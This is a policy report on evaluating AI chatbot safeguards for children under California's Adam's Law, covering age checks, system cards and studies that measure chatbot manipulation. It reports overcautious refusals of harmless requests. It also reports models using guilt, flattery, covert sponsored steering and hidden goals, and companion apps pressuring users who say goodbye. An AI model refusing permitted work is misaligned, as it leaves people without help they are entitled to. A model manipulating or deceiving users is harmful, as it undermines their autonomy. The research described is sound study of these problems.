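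**Human review.** Trained reviewers can weigh context that a classifier misreads, but they usually see only the cases sent to them, and they need to know what to do next. The committee's analysis describes a case in which OpenAI's systems flagged an account for posts about gun violence. The company banned the account but did not alert the Canadian police. Eight months later, in February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI then discovered that she had opened another account. An examiner can look for weak follow-up after a successful detection by checking the reviewers' instructions, their case notes and the time between each flag and the action that followed.

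**Age estimation.** Safeguards for children protect only the users an operator identifies as children, unless it applies them to everyone. Adam's Law allows either approach. In an app, the operator relies mainly on an age signal from the device's operating system, which places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. In a web browser, there may be no signal, so the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. Rules the attorney general proposed in May 2026 would let operators use facial analysis, government identification and certain cryptographic methods to do this, but not rely on the user's own word.

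The signal in the app may be the weaker of the two checks because it is based on the age someone enters when setting up the device. Users can easily enter a false age, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s Digital Age Assurance Act should make age disclosure voluntary*. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the proposed rules says that an operator cannot ignore its own clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong.

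Some companies also estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the time of day and the age of the account, and acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect. Even a fairly accurate system can misjudge many people. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are children, and its system recognises 90% of the children and mistakes 5% of the adults for children. It misses 10,000 children and puts 45,000 adults in teen mode, so a third of the people in teen mode are adults. An examiner's main evidence is these two error rates, measured on people whose ages are known. The proposed rules require operators to use methods they can test in this way and to report publicly on them.

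**Limits on memory and session length.** These limits are meant to reduce compulsive use and to keep other safeguards from weakening as a conversation grows or as a chatbot draws on months of personal disclosures. Account settings and usage logs provide excellent evidence of them. However, a child can get around them by switching to another company's chatbot or borrowing an adult's account. Turning memory off can also be dangerous, because the chatbot then can't take into account that a child mentioned self-harm the day before. The law therefore lets operators keep information necessary for the child's safety even when memory is off.

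**Bias controls.** Software that selects people needs different safeguards, because discrimination often shows only across many decisions. In the earlier example, the software shortlists fewer women than men, partly because it marks down gaps in employment. Its developer could drop that factor, retrain the software on more representative data, or choose the version with the smallest difference in selection rates from several equally accurate ones. Dropping a factor often achieves less than people expect, because other inputs, such as years of continuous service, contain much of the same information. Separate cut-off scores for men and women would close the gap directly, but US law forbids employers to use them in employment tests. An examiner would want the list of inputs, the alternatives the developer rejected and, if the company records applicants' sex, the selection rates before and after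 each change.

### Why a time limit is easier to check than emotional reliance

To check the two-hour daily limit, an examiner can open an account for a fictional 15-year-old and chat until the service stops, then try a second device and another of the operator's chatbots. She can also search the usage logs for every child's account that passed 120 minutes in a day without a parent's permission. This covers all recorded use, not just a sample. She will need to settle a few details, such as when a day begins and, for the one-hour limit, whether a five-minute pause starts a new session. Another examiner using the same definitions and logs should then reach the same answer.

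"Encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support" is much harder to judge. Suppose a 14-year-old writes that her friends ignored her at lunch, and the chatbot replies that it is sorry and that she can talk to it whenever she likes. Examiners may disagree about whether this is ordinary kindness or an invitation to depend on the chatbot. The answer may depend on whether the chatbot also suggests talking to a friend, or on how often it has made the same offer this month, and the single reply shows neither. The crisis protocol adds a further difficulty because it requires the service to support a child in danger. If the examiners agree that the chatbot encouraged reliance, they still have to decide whether the operator's measures against it were reasonable.

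An operator could substitute a narrower rule, such as banning the chatbot from claiming to understand a child better than her friends do. That is easy to test, but the chatbot could encourage reliance in many other ways. The flattery rule raised the same difficulty during drafting. The earlier draft banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined partly by whether they served to increase engagement and were likely to impair the user's autonomy. The Chamber of Commerce coalition objected that this was subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct. The final law instead bans "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". An examiner no longer needs evidence about engagement or autonomy, but still has to judge how much praise is proportionate in a given context, such as a reply to a 13-year-old's poem.

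A rule that is easy to check may protect few children. A harmful exchange can take five minutes, and a child who reaches the limit can carry on elsewhere. The trade group TechNet argued that fixed limits make little sense for a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for schoolwork, and that operators should set limits according to each product's risks. The law's supporters replied that strict defaults spare parents from keeping up with every new control. Parents can also raise the limits, though a teenager whose parents never link an account cannot get them raised. On balance, the fixed limits seem worth having as a minimum, provided nobody treats them as evidence about the other safeguards on the list.

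### What the safeguards cost

The most common objection to age checks concerns privacy. EFF, a US digital-rights group, objects that California's age-signal law requires people to give operating systems their age or birth date. It argues that sharing this information with more companies increases the risk of misuse and data breaches, and that the system does not account for shared devices, which are common in low-income households. EFF would prefer a privacy law that gives people of all ages control over their data. Such a law would reduce how much information chatbot companies hold about children, but it would do little to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

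Privacy groups disagree about how serious the problem is. EPIC (2026) applauded the proposed rules for browsers as protective of both privacy and free speech. EPIC (2025) had earlier said the rules should "prioritize privacy over accuracy" and urged the state to favour methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that a user is an adult without revealing anything else. But if a more private method makes more mistakes, more children will lose their protections or more adults will receive restrictions meant for children.

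The crisis protocol raises a separate privacy problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that, under California's earlier chatbot law, operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to detect suicidal thoughts. Adam's Law requires operators to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years after certain crises and forbids them from deleting the child's account during that time. These records could help a bereaved family or an examiner find out what happened, but they are among the most damaging a company could leak.

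Safeguards for children can also restrict adults. If an operator chooses to treat everyone as a child, adults have the same time limits until the operator actually knows they are over 18. ChatGPT applies its teen protections when it is unsure of a user's age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). An adult in this position loses romantic role play, among other things, and can restore it by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many users object to having to hand over more personal details to correct the company's mistake. OpenAI says that it never receives the document or selfie, that Persona deletes them within seven days, and that nobody has to verify their age to keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on. This answers much of the worry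 about storage, but the adult still has to choose between the restrictions and the check. The California Department of Justice proposes to require an appeals process for age decisions.

Safeguards can also make a chatbot refuse harmless requests. A student who asks about the effects of alcohol for a health class may be refused because the operator fears the answer could look like encouragement. Adam's Law penalises harmful replies but not needless refusals, so a cautious company has a reason to refuse too often. The statute partly addresses this problem because it targets *encouraging* drinking, which leaves room to explain what alcohol does, and expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances. An examiner can test for excessive caution by asking harmless questions on sensitive subjects and counting the refusals, although the law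 does not specifically require this.

Some opponents of the bill argued that a vague ban on flattery would invite censorship and might violate the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. The committee's staff replied that a chatbot has no speech rights, and that the bill mostly concerned conduct that could make an adult legally liable if directed at a child. The comparison with an adult is more convincing for sexual material than for excessive praise. The staff also acknowledged that courts are only beginning to deal with the question. In one Florida case, a judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence, but the parties later settled. Lecher (2026), in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*, reports that Meta, TikTok and Google are now challenging a separate California law on addictive social media features.

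A company that finds all this too costly can exclude children instead. Character.AI announced in 2025, after several lawsuits, that it would do so. Excluding children frees a company from most of the duties in Adam's Law, but children lose whatever help the chatbot gave them. If the company's age checks are poor, some children will still use the chatbot and be treated as adults, without the time limits, the crisis protocol for children or the rules against simulated romance.

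## What can documentation prove?

Companies must keep records on many of these safeguards, and an examiner usually reads the records before running tests. On its own, a document shows only what a company said or decided. It becomes evidence about the product only when a reader can trace the statement to a test that someone else could check.

### What the main documents contain

The risk assessment under Adam's Law must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each of the four covered harms and describe the methods at a high level, according to the text on CalMatters. The operator must cite the public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and research it consulted, and describe any other tests it ran and any outside experts or child-safety groups that helped it develop new methods. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify not running other tests.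 This requirement is useful because a developer can train a model on the public questions, and a general benchmark may not cover what a particular product does.

The statute does not require sample sizes, model versions or pass marks. Because it refers to "any evaluation", an operator that never tested for discrimination might argue that it had no results to summarise, although the assessment must be "comprehensive". One assessment can cover several comparable chatbots, so an examiner should check which of them the operator actually tested. The operator has to publish a separate child safety policy rather than the assessment, and that policy describes its protections only at a high level.

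The EU AI Act's technical documentation is much more detailed, but the duty to produce it is among those postponed for high-risk systems. The contents listed in Annex IV include the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin and labelling of the training data, the arrangements for human oversight, and a plan for monitoring the system once it is in use. Providers must state how accurate the system is for the specific groups they intend it to be used on, explain how they measured potentially discriminatory impacts, and attach test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Under Article 9, they must also test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. They must keep the file for ten years and show it to regulators on request. For the hiring software that shortlisted fewer women than men, the file should show whether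 the gap was visible before release and who signed the test report.

Under the EU Code of Practice, providers of the most advanced models write a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The report describes the model and its expected uses, the results of risk evaluations, the safeguards, and any reports from outside evaluators. The provider must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but they let a reader see what the provider counts as a pass.

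System cards are the reports that developers publish when they release a model. Companies largely choose what goes in them, and the cards have grown very long. Workroom Productions (2026), a software tester's site, counts six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 pages in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Products built on the models often have no card. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Only four of the agents had their own card. The researchers judged 13 agents to be highly autonomous, and the developers of only four of those had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

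### Tracing a claim to its evidence

Suppose that an operator's risk assessment contains the sentence "the model handles self-harm safely in 98% of cases". An examiner would try to trace it to a test, a dated model version, a sample, a pass mark set in advance and a decision that followed. As it stands, the sentence leads to none of them. Before it could count as evidence, the operator would need to add:

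- what the testers did, including whether they scored single replies or whole conversations, and in which languages
- what "safely" means, who or what scored the replies, and how often clinicians agreed with the scores
- the model version, the date, and the system prompt and filters in place
- how many cases there were, who chose them, and how many involved somebody at risk
- separate results for children and for people who only hint at self-harm
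- the pass mark, and the date when the company fixed it
- what the model did in the other 2% of cases, and what the company did about it
- any test runs that the company left out

The mix of test cases can matter more than the overall score. A test might use 1,000 messages, of which 900 are harmless questions, such as a student asking about suicide rates for an essay, and 100 come from people at risk. The model could answer every harmless question well, mishandle 20 of the 100 dangerous cases, and still score 98%. A test also needs more dangerous cases to rule out rarer failures.

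Documentation can just as easily omit the version and settings that were tested. In an account of its work on users' well-being, Anthropic says it evaluates Claude's replies about suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. That makes sense for a developer, but it doesn't measure how the app responds with its system prompt. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, compared with using the API without a system prompt. Neither result would describe a companion chatbot that another operator builds on the same model with its own prompt.

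Readers also need to know what caused a score to rise. *Section 8*, an online digest of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that the model responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, which score whole conversations, compared with 64% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The digest attributes the improvement to updated graders that check for crisis referrals, among other things. The comparison is fair if Anthropic scored both models with the new graders, but if it used different graders for each, the scores don't show how much of the 30-point gain came from the model.

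Companies have to set pass marks before testing, because afterwards they can choose whatever score their model got. The last link, the decision, shows whether the test had any consequences. Companies sometimes see a warning and release anyway, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a more encouraging example. Anthropic states there that the results come from the final versions of the models unless it says otherwise. It reports some regressions in how the model responds to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It also reports that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with these and other problems, and that it is working on them in training for future models. A reader can see how a bad result led to a decision. The examiner would then want the results from after the prompt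 change, and would ask what protects people who use the model through other companies' apps, which do not have that prompt.

A better version of the 98% entry might read as follows. On 4 May 2027, the company ran 600 scripted conversations with simulated at-risk teenagers on version 3.2 of its app, with all filters on. Two clinicians scored each conversation against a published rubric, and 588 (98%) passed. The company had set a pass mark of 99% in March, so the app failed the test. The company delayed the release, retrained its crisis classifier and ran the test again with new conversations.

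Some readers will also want to know more about the testers. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for evaluation reports that covers who the auditors were, what resources and access they had, and what protected the integrity of the process. An operator could add most of this to its risk assessment in a page or two.

### Safety cases

Claim tracing works on one sentence at a time. To find out whether a company's claims together show that its product is safe, an examiner can ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence attached to each step. The author starts with one main claim, splits it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and continues until each rests on a test, a record or an openly stated assumption. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms.

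For a chatbot that applies its children's crisis protocol only to accounts it has identified as children's, the main claim might be that a child in crisis gets a safe reply and a referral. It depends on at least five smaller claims:

1. The age check identifies the user as a child.
2. The classifier notices the danger.
3. The reply is safe and contains a referral.
4. The test conversations resemble real ones.
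5. The version in use is the version that the company tested.

The 98% figure supports only the third claim. Suppose the company has also measured the first two at 90% each. If the errors are independent, all three steps succeed for 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 79%, of children in crisis. The errors may well be correlated, since the classifier and the main model could both miss a teenager who only hints at suicide. The true figure would then be somewhat higher, but still well below 98%.

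The fourth claim may rest only on the test designers' judgement. A reader could easily overlook that in a 200-page system card, but a safety case makes the missing evidence visible. The company can then supply the evidence, for example by comparing its scripts with a sample of real conversations, or admit that it is relying on an assumption. The EU Code requires much the same kind of argument, since providers must justify the remaining risk and say when the justification would fail.

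Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The method exposes a weak step only if someone looks for one, and a diagram cannot show a hazard that nobody wrote down.

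### How good the documents are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), published in December 2025, is the latest edition of the best-known survey of what AI developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then respond.

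The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, and none of them makes the best-known public chatbots. The average was 58 in 2024, but much of the drop could come from changes in the method, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers made several stricter. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

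The results on risks and safeguards are more useful to an examiner than the totals.

| What the company disclosed | Companies (out of 13) |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it added in later training | 8 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether the safeguards work | 3 |
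| Code and prompts for repeating those safeguard tests | 0 |

The three companies that published tests of their safeguards were Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. At least six of the 13 companies disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring model versions, which makes it hard to match a test result to the model in use. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 shows that IBM revealed a great deal about its model but doesn't show whether the model treats people well. Information about what happens after release is especially scarce. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that tracks what developers share, finds that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

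System prompts offer a different view, because companies write them for the model and have less reason to polish them for the public. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, examined the prompts of 88 commercial products, taken from six online collections of leaked or disclosed prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out relevant passages, and six trained annotators screened them. Three experts then made the final decisions, labelling each passage as protective or problematic on eight dimensions, including privacy, fairness, and user control and manipulation. A "problematic" label required all three to agree.

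All but one product had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had them on all eight dimensions. In 34 products, at least one instruction worked against users, such as "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant". The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including "Never end or suggest ending the conversation". An examiner who found either line in the prompt of a children's chatbot in California would have a strong lead, because Adam's Law requires operators to take measures against chatbots that claim to be human or discourage breaks.

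These figures need some caution because leaked prompts may be out of date, and products with better-protected prompts may be missing. The researchers found a second copy of the prompt in another collection for 50 of the 88 products, though the copies often differed. The sample includes 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants but very few companion apps. User control and manipulation had the highest share of products with a problematic instruction (18.2%), but Lin and colleagues link this pattern to coding tools and agents that act without asking the user first, which is very different from emotional pressure. The study also did not test whether the models obeyed their prompts.

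*AISPA* mentions 3,249 instructions in its abstract, but its data section reports 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages. The percentages of products do not depend on these totals, but an examiner who found such a mismatch in a company's risk assessment should ask about it.

### Accountability or good writing?

Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and unnecessary, and that poor records leave auditors unable to check how a company collected, labelled and validated its data. A legal duty to document makes the work harder to skip. Adam's Law also requires operators to keep the documents that auditors need until five years after the chatbot goes out of use. If a child came to harm in 2030, a prosecutor could use those documents to compare what the operator knew at release with what it did afterwards. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*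 (Samadi, 2026) argues more modestly that system cards do not verify safety but do let others inspect a company's claims.

The main objection is that skilful writing can make weak evidence look strong. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, a problem they consider common across the industry. They also object that Anthropic gave little prominence to its safety regressions, including one on self-harm, and placed them under a reassuring headline. This objection seems only partly fair, because the card's executive summary openly mentions the self-harm regression, though only after saying that the models generally perform much like their predecessors.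 The researchers could make the criticism only because Anthropic had published the result.

Longer documents can also look like progress. Lin and colleagues found that the average number of protective instructions in a prompt rose from 15 in 2024 to 38 in late 2025. But the prompts more than tripled in length over the same period, so the number of protective instructions grew more slowly than the text. Counting instructions can also understate a model's safeguards, because a model that has learned in training to refer people to a crisis line may not need an instruction to do so.

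After Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores for the Transparency Index, the companies corrected, clarified or added information, and the average score rose by almost ten points. The public gained information, but these changes did not make any model safer. Legal duties do not guarantee disclosure. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the research group had found 39 summaries and believed 20 more were missing.

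On balance, the documents are worth requiring, but regulators should care less about length and fluency than about the parts that are hardest to embellish, such as signed test reports, random samples of replies and complete logs. They should also consider that honest reporting can put a company at a disadvantage. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results can invite lawsuits, and a developer that never tests for self-harm has no decline to report. A regulator could reduce the advantage of not testing by making operators explain every covered harm for which they have no results, and by treating a missing test at least as seriously as a bad score that the operator disclosed and acted on.

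## How do testers measure manipulation?

A company that reports little manipulation by its chatbot could have measured how often the chatbot uses manipulative tactics, such as guilt or false urgency, or how much those tactics change what people believe or do. Frequency is easier to measure because testers need only the chatbot's replies, while measuring the effect requires human participants.

How often a system attempts manipulation does not show how much it influences people, or vice versa. A chatbot might try to make users feel guilty in every conversation but influence nobody because they find it irritating. Another might tell one well-chosen lie in a thousand conversations and cost a user her savings. A large effect does not prove manipulation either, since people also change their minds when given good evidence.

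In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics and how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them, in studies with 10,101 participants. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They also instructed it either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive anyone, depending on the participant. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was not. A tester who only counted tactics would have rated the first version more than three times as dangerous as the second, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two in how often participants changed their beliefs or acted on them.

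Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other people. These correlations are exploratory, so they are weak evidence about any single tactic.

### Prompt sets

The cheapest way to estimate how often a model manipulates users is to send it a fixed set of prompts and have a grader model score the replies. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built the best-known set, *DarkBench*. Its 660 prompts are designed to elicit six dark patterns: promoting the developer's own products, feigning friendship to retain the user, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text that the user only wanted summarised or rephrased. The researchers gave each prompt once to each of 14 models,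 and three grader models scored all 9,240 replies.

On average, the graders found dark patterns in 48% of the replies. Rates by model ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and rates by pattern ranged from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. Ordinary users presumably meet these patterns less often, because they rarely write prompts designed to provoke them. The average also combines very different behaviours, including writing misinformation that the user asked for.

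Prompt sets are better suited to comparing models, or versions of one model, under identical conditions, but they become outdated quickly even for this purpose. All 14 models tested are now old, and newer ones may have been trained on the public prompts. Kran and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on DarkBench to remove dark patterns. This should improve a model's score, but an examiner would need new prompts to find out whether the model had stopped manipulating people. The tests also left out the products' private system prompts.

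### Simulated conversations

Some testers have one language model play a user and talk to the model under test, because a single reply can't show pressure that builds up over a conversation. In *CogManip* (2026), Yue, Yan and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 four-turn scenarios. Each scenario gives the simulated user a personality, some weaknesses and a dilemma, and gives the model under test an objective that the user cannot see. GPT-4o played the user and also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies.

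Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All four rank high on general ability, but so does GPT-5.4, which scored significantly lower. Greater ability therefore does not necessarily mean more manipulation. Flattery was among the most frequent strategies. The grader recorded no flat denials of facts in the 13,000 conversations.

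Yue and colleagues also estimated the effect of manipulation by scoring the simulated user's resistance, meaning how well it kept its own judgement. Fabricated facts and faked authority were rare, but a one-point increase in either score was associated with a drop in resistance at least three times as large as for flattery. This again suggests that the most common tactics are not the most powerful, though the evidence is weak because the experiment involved no real users. GPT-4o may also have scored some conversations as more manipulative partly because the simulated user gave in.

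Simulated users differ from people in ways that can affect measurements of manipulation. *ChatBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when prompted to act like a person answering questions with an AI's help, failed to reproduce human mistakes and scored far too high. Fine-tuning it on real conversations brought it much closer to human behaviour. Gemini also used manipulative tactics more often when Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model.

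The largest recent simulation is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), in which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues put ten models through 48,540 six-turn conversations. They wrote matching scenarios for teenagers and adults and drew 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. In the evaluations that tested for harmful behaviour, the models avoided it 53.1% of the time. The measures also cover subjects such as physical safety, privacy and learning, so the other 46.9% is not a rate of manipulation. To assess manipulation, an examiner would have to select the relevant measures, which the public website allows, and read some of the transcripts behind them.

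### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

In 83.3% of ImpactBench cases, most of the experts who reviewed the conversation agreed with the grader. Graders miss some manipulation and flag some harmless conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that epidemiologists developed in the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

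The correction needs two figures, which the tester gets by running the grader on conversations that people have already labelled. Sensitivity is the share of manipulative conversations that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it passes. The rate the grader reports is then a mixture of correct flags and false alarms, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out:

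observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of conversations as manipulative. The estimated true rate of manipulation is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.4%. In a test of 1,000 conversations, about 34 would be manipulative, and the grader would catch 31 of them. It would also flag 29 of the other 966, so nearly half of its 60 flags would be false alarms.

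The correction can also change how models compare. If the same grader flags 4% of another model's conversations, the corrected rate is about 1.1%. The estimated ratio between the two models' rates is then roughly 3 to 1, compared with 6 to 4 before the correction.

A corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity as well. If the specificity of 0.97 came from a grader wrongly flagging six of 200 harmless conversations, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 1.4% and 6.4%, and the corrected rate between zero and about 5%. For rare behaviour, labelling more harmless conversations is often the best use of the tester's money.

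The method also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on every model. Kran and colleagues found signs that it can fail, because their Gemini grader judged Gemini models' promotion of their own brand less harshly than the GPT and Claude graders did. Testers who compare models should therefore check the grader's error rate on each one.

The labelled conversations must also resemble those in the test. Akbulut and colleagues' grader was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the grader had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. A correction based on the clear examples would have greatly overstated the grader's accuracy on borderline replies.

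It isn't obvious that anybody has the right answer on those replies. When experts labelled a small sample of the hard set, their agreement with the grader was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts' agreement with the lay labellers was slightly below 0. The formula can correct a grader's departures from a set of human labels, but the tester still has to decide whose labels to use.

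### Experiments with people

To measure a model's effect on people, testers need participants and a comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants in Britain, the United States and India for studies of policy, finance and health. Each participant rated an opinion from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five turns or read information cards that leaned towards one side, and then rated the opinion again. The researchers also looked at behaviour, such as whether participants would stake a small bonus on their chosen investment strategy or give up part of the bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

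Compared with the cards, the model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Testers who try a product on one topic in one country may therefore learn little about its effects elsewhere.

The comparison with cards is imperfect because people may find any conversation more absorbing. Comparing the two versions of the model isolates the tactics better. Instructions to manipulate produced more belief change on some measures in finance and health, but not in policy, the only subject where the researchers counted tactics.

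Much larger experiments have measured persuasion in general. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with human persuaders who had time to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed more minds about British policy than the humans did, relative to a control group that had chatted with a model about something neutral.

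These results show that chatbots can have large effects on opinion, but not that they manipulate people. Measuring a change in opinion doesn't distinguish a model that used accurate facts from one that invented them, so somebody also has to check the claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

A shopping experiment comes closer to isolating manipulation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better on average than the rest. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but didn't promote them, the figure was 26.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2%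 chose one, and results were similar for all five models tested.

Only 22.3% of those who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut the share who chose a sponsored book to 40.7% and the share who reported bias to 14.6%. The covert version was still much more effective than the search page. A tester who relied on users to report bias would have missed most of the steering in both versions.

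Noticing manipulation and resisting it also seem to be partly separate. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that used scripted dark patterns. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them toward. Brief warnings at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%, although people who received them did not flag significantly more replies. The 71.7% overstates the effect of the dark patterns because many people would have followed honest advice too, and no group used an honest chatbot for comparison.

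### Does sycophancy change people?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models flatter users and what effect this has. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An earlier version of the paper (2025) describes a test using 2,000 posts from an online forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

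To measure how sycophancy affects users, the researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so high user satisfaction is poor evidence that a chatbot treats people well.

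One conversation may have only a passing effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI rather than to friends and family, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

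These effects are small, and the satisfaction measure was only exploratory. But the chatbot forgot everything between conversations, so a product with memory might have a stronger influence. In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

### Real products

Some testers examine finished apps. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested six publicly available companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short chats per app, ending each with a goodbye. Two of the researchers then classified the apps' replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

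The share of all conversations with a manipulative reply must be lower, because many people leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three other collections of chats. If users of the five apps behave similarly, about 4% to 9% of conversations would end in a manipulative reply. Both this range and the 37.4% measure frequency, so a report should say whether its figure is a share of all conversations or only of farewells.

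The researchers then measured the effect of different replies on 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave immediately or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
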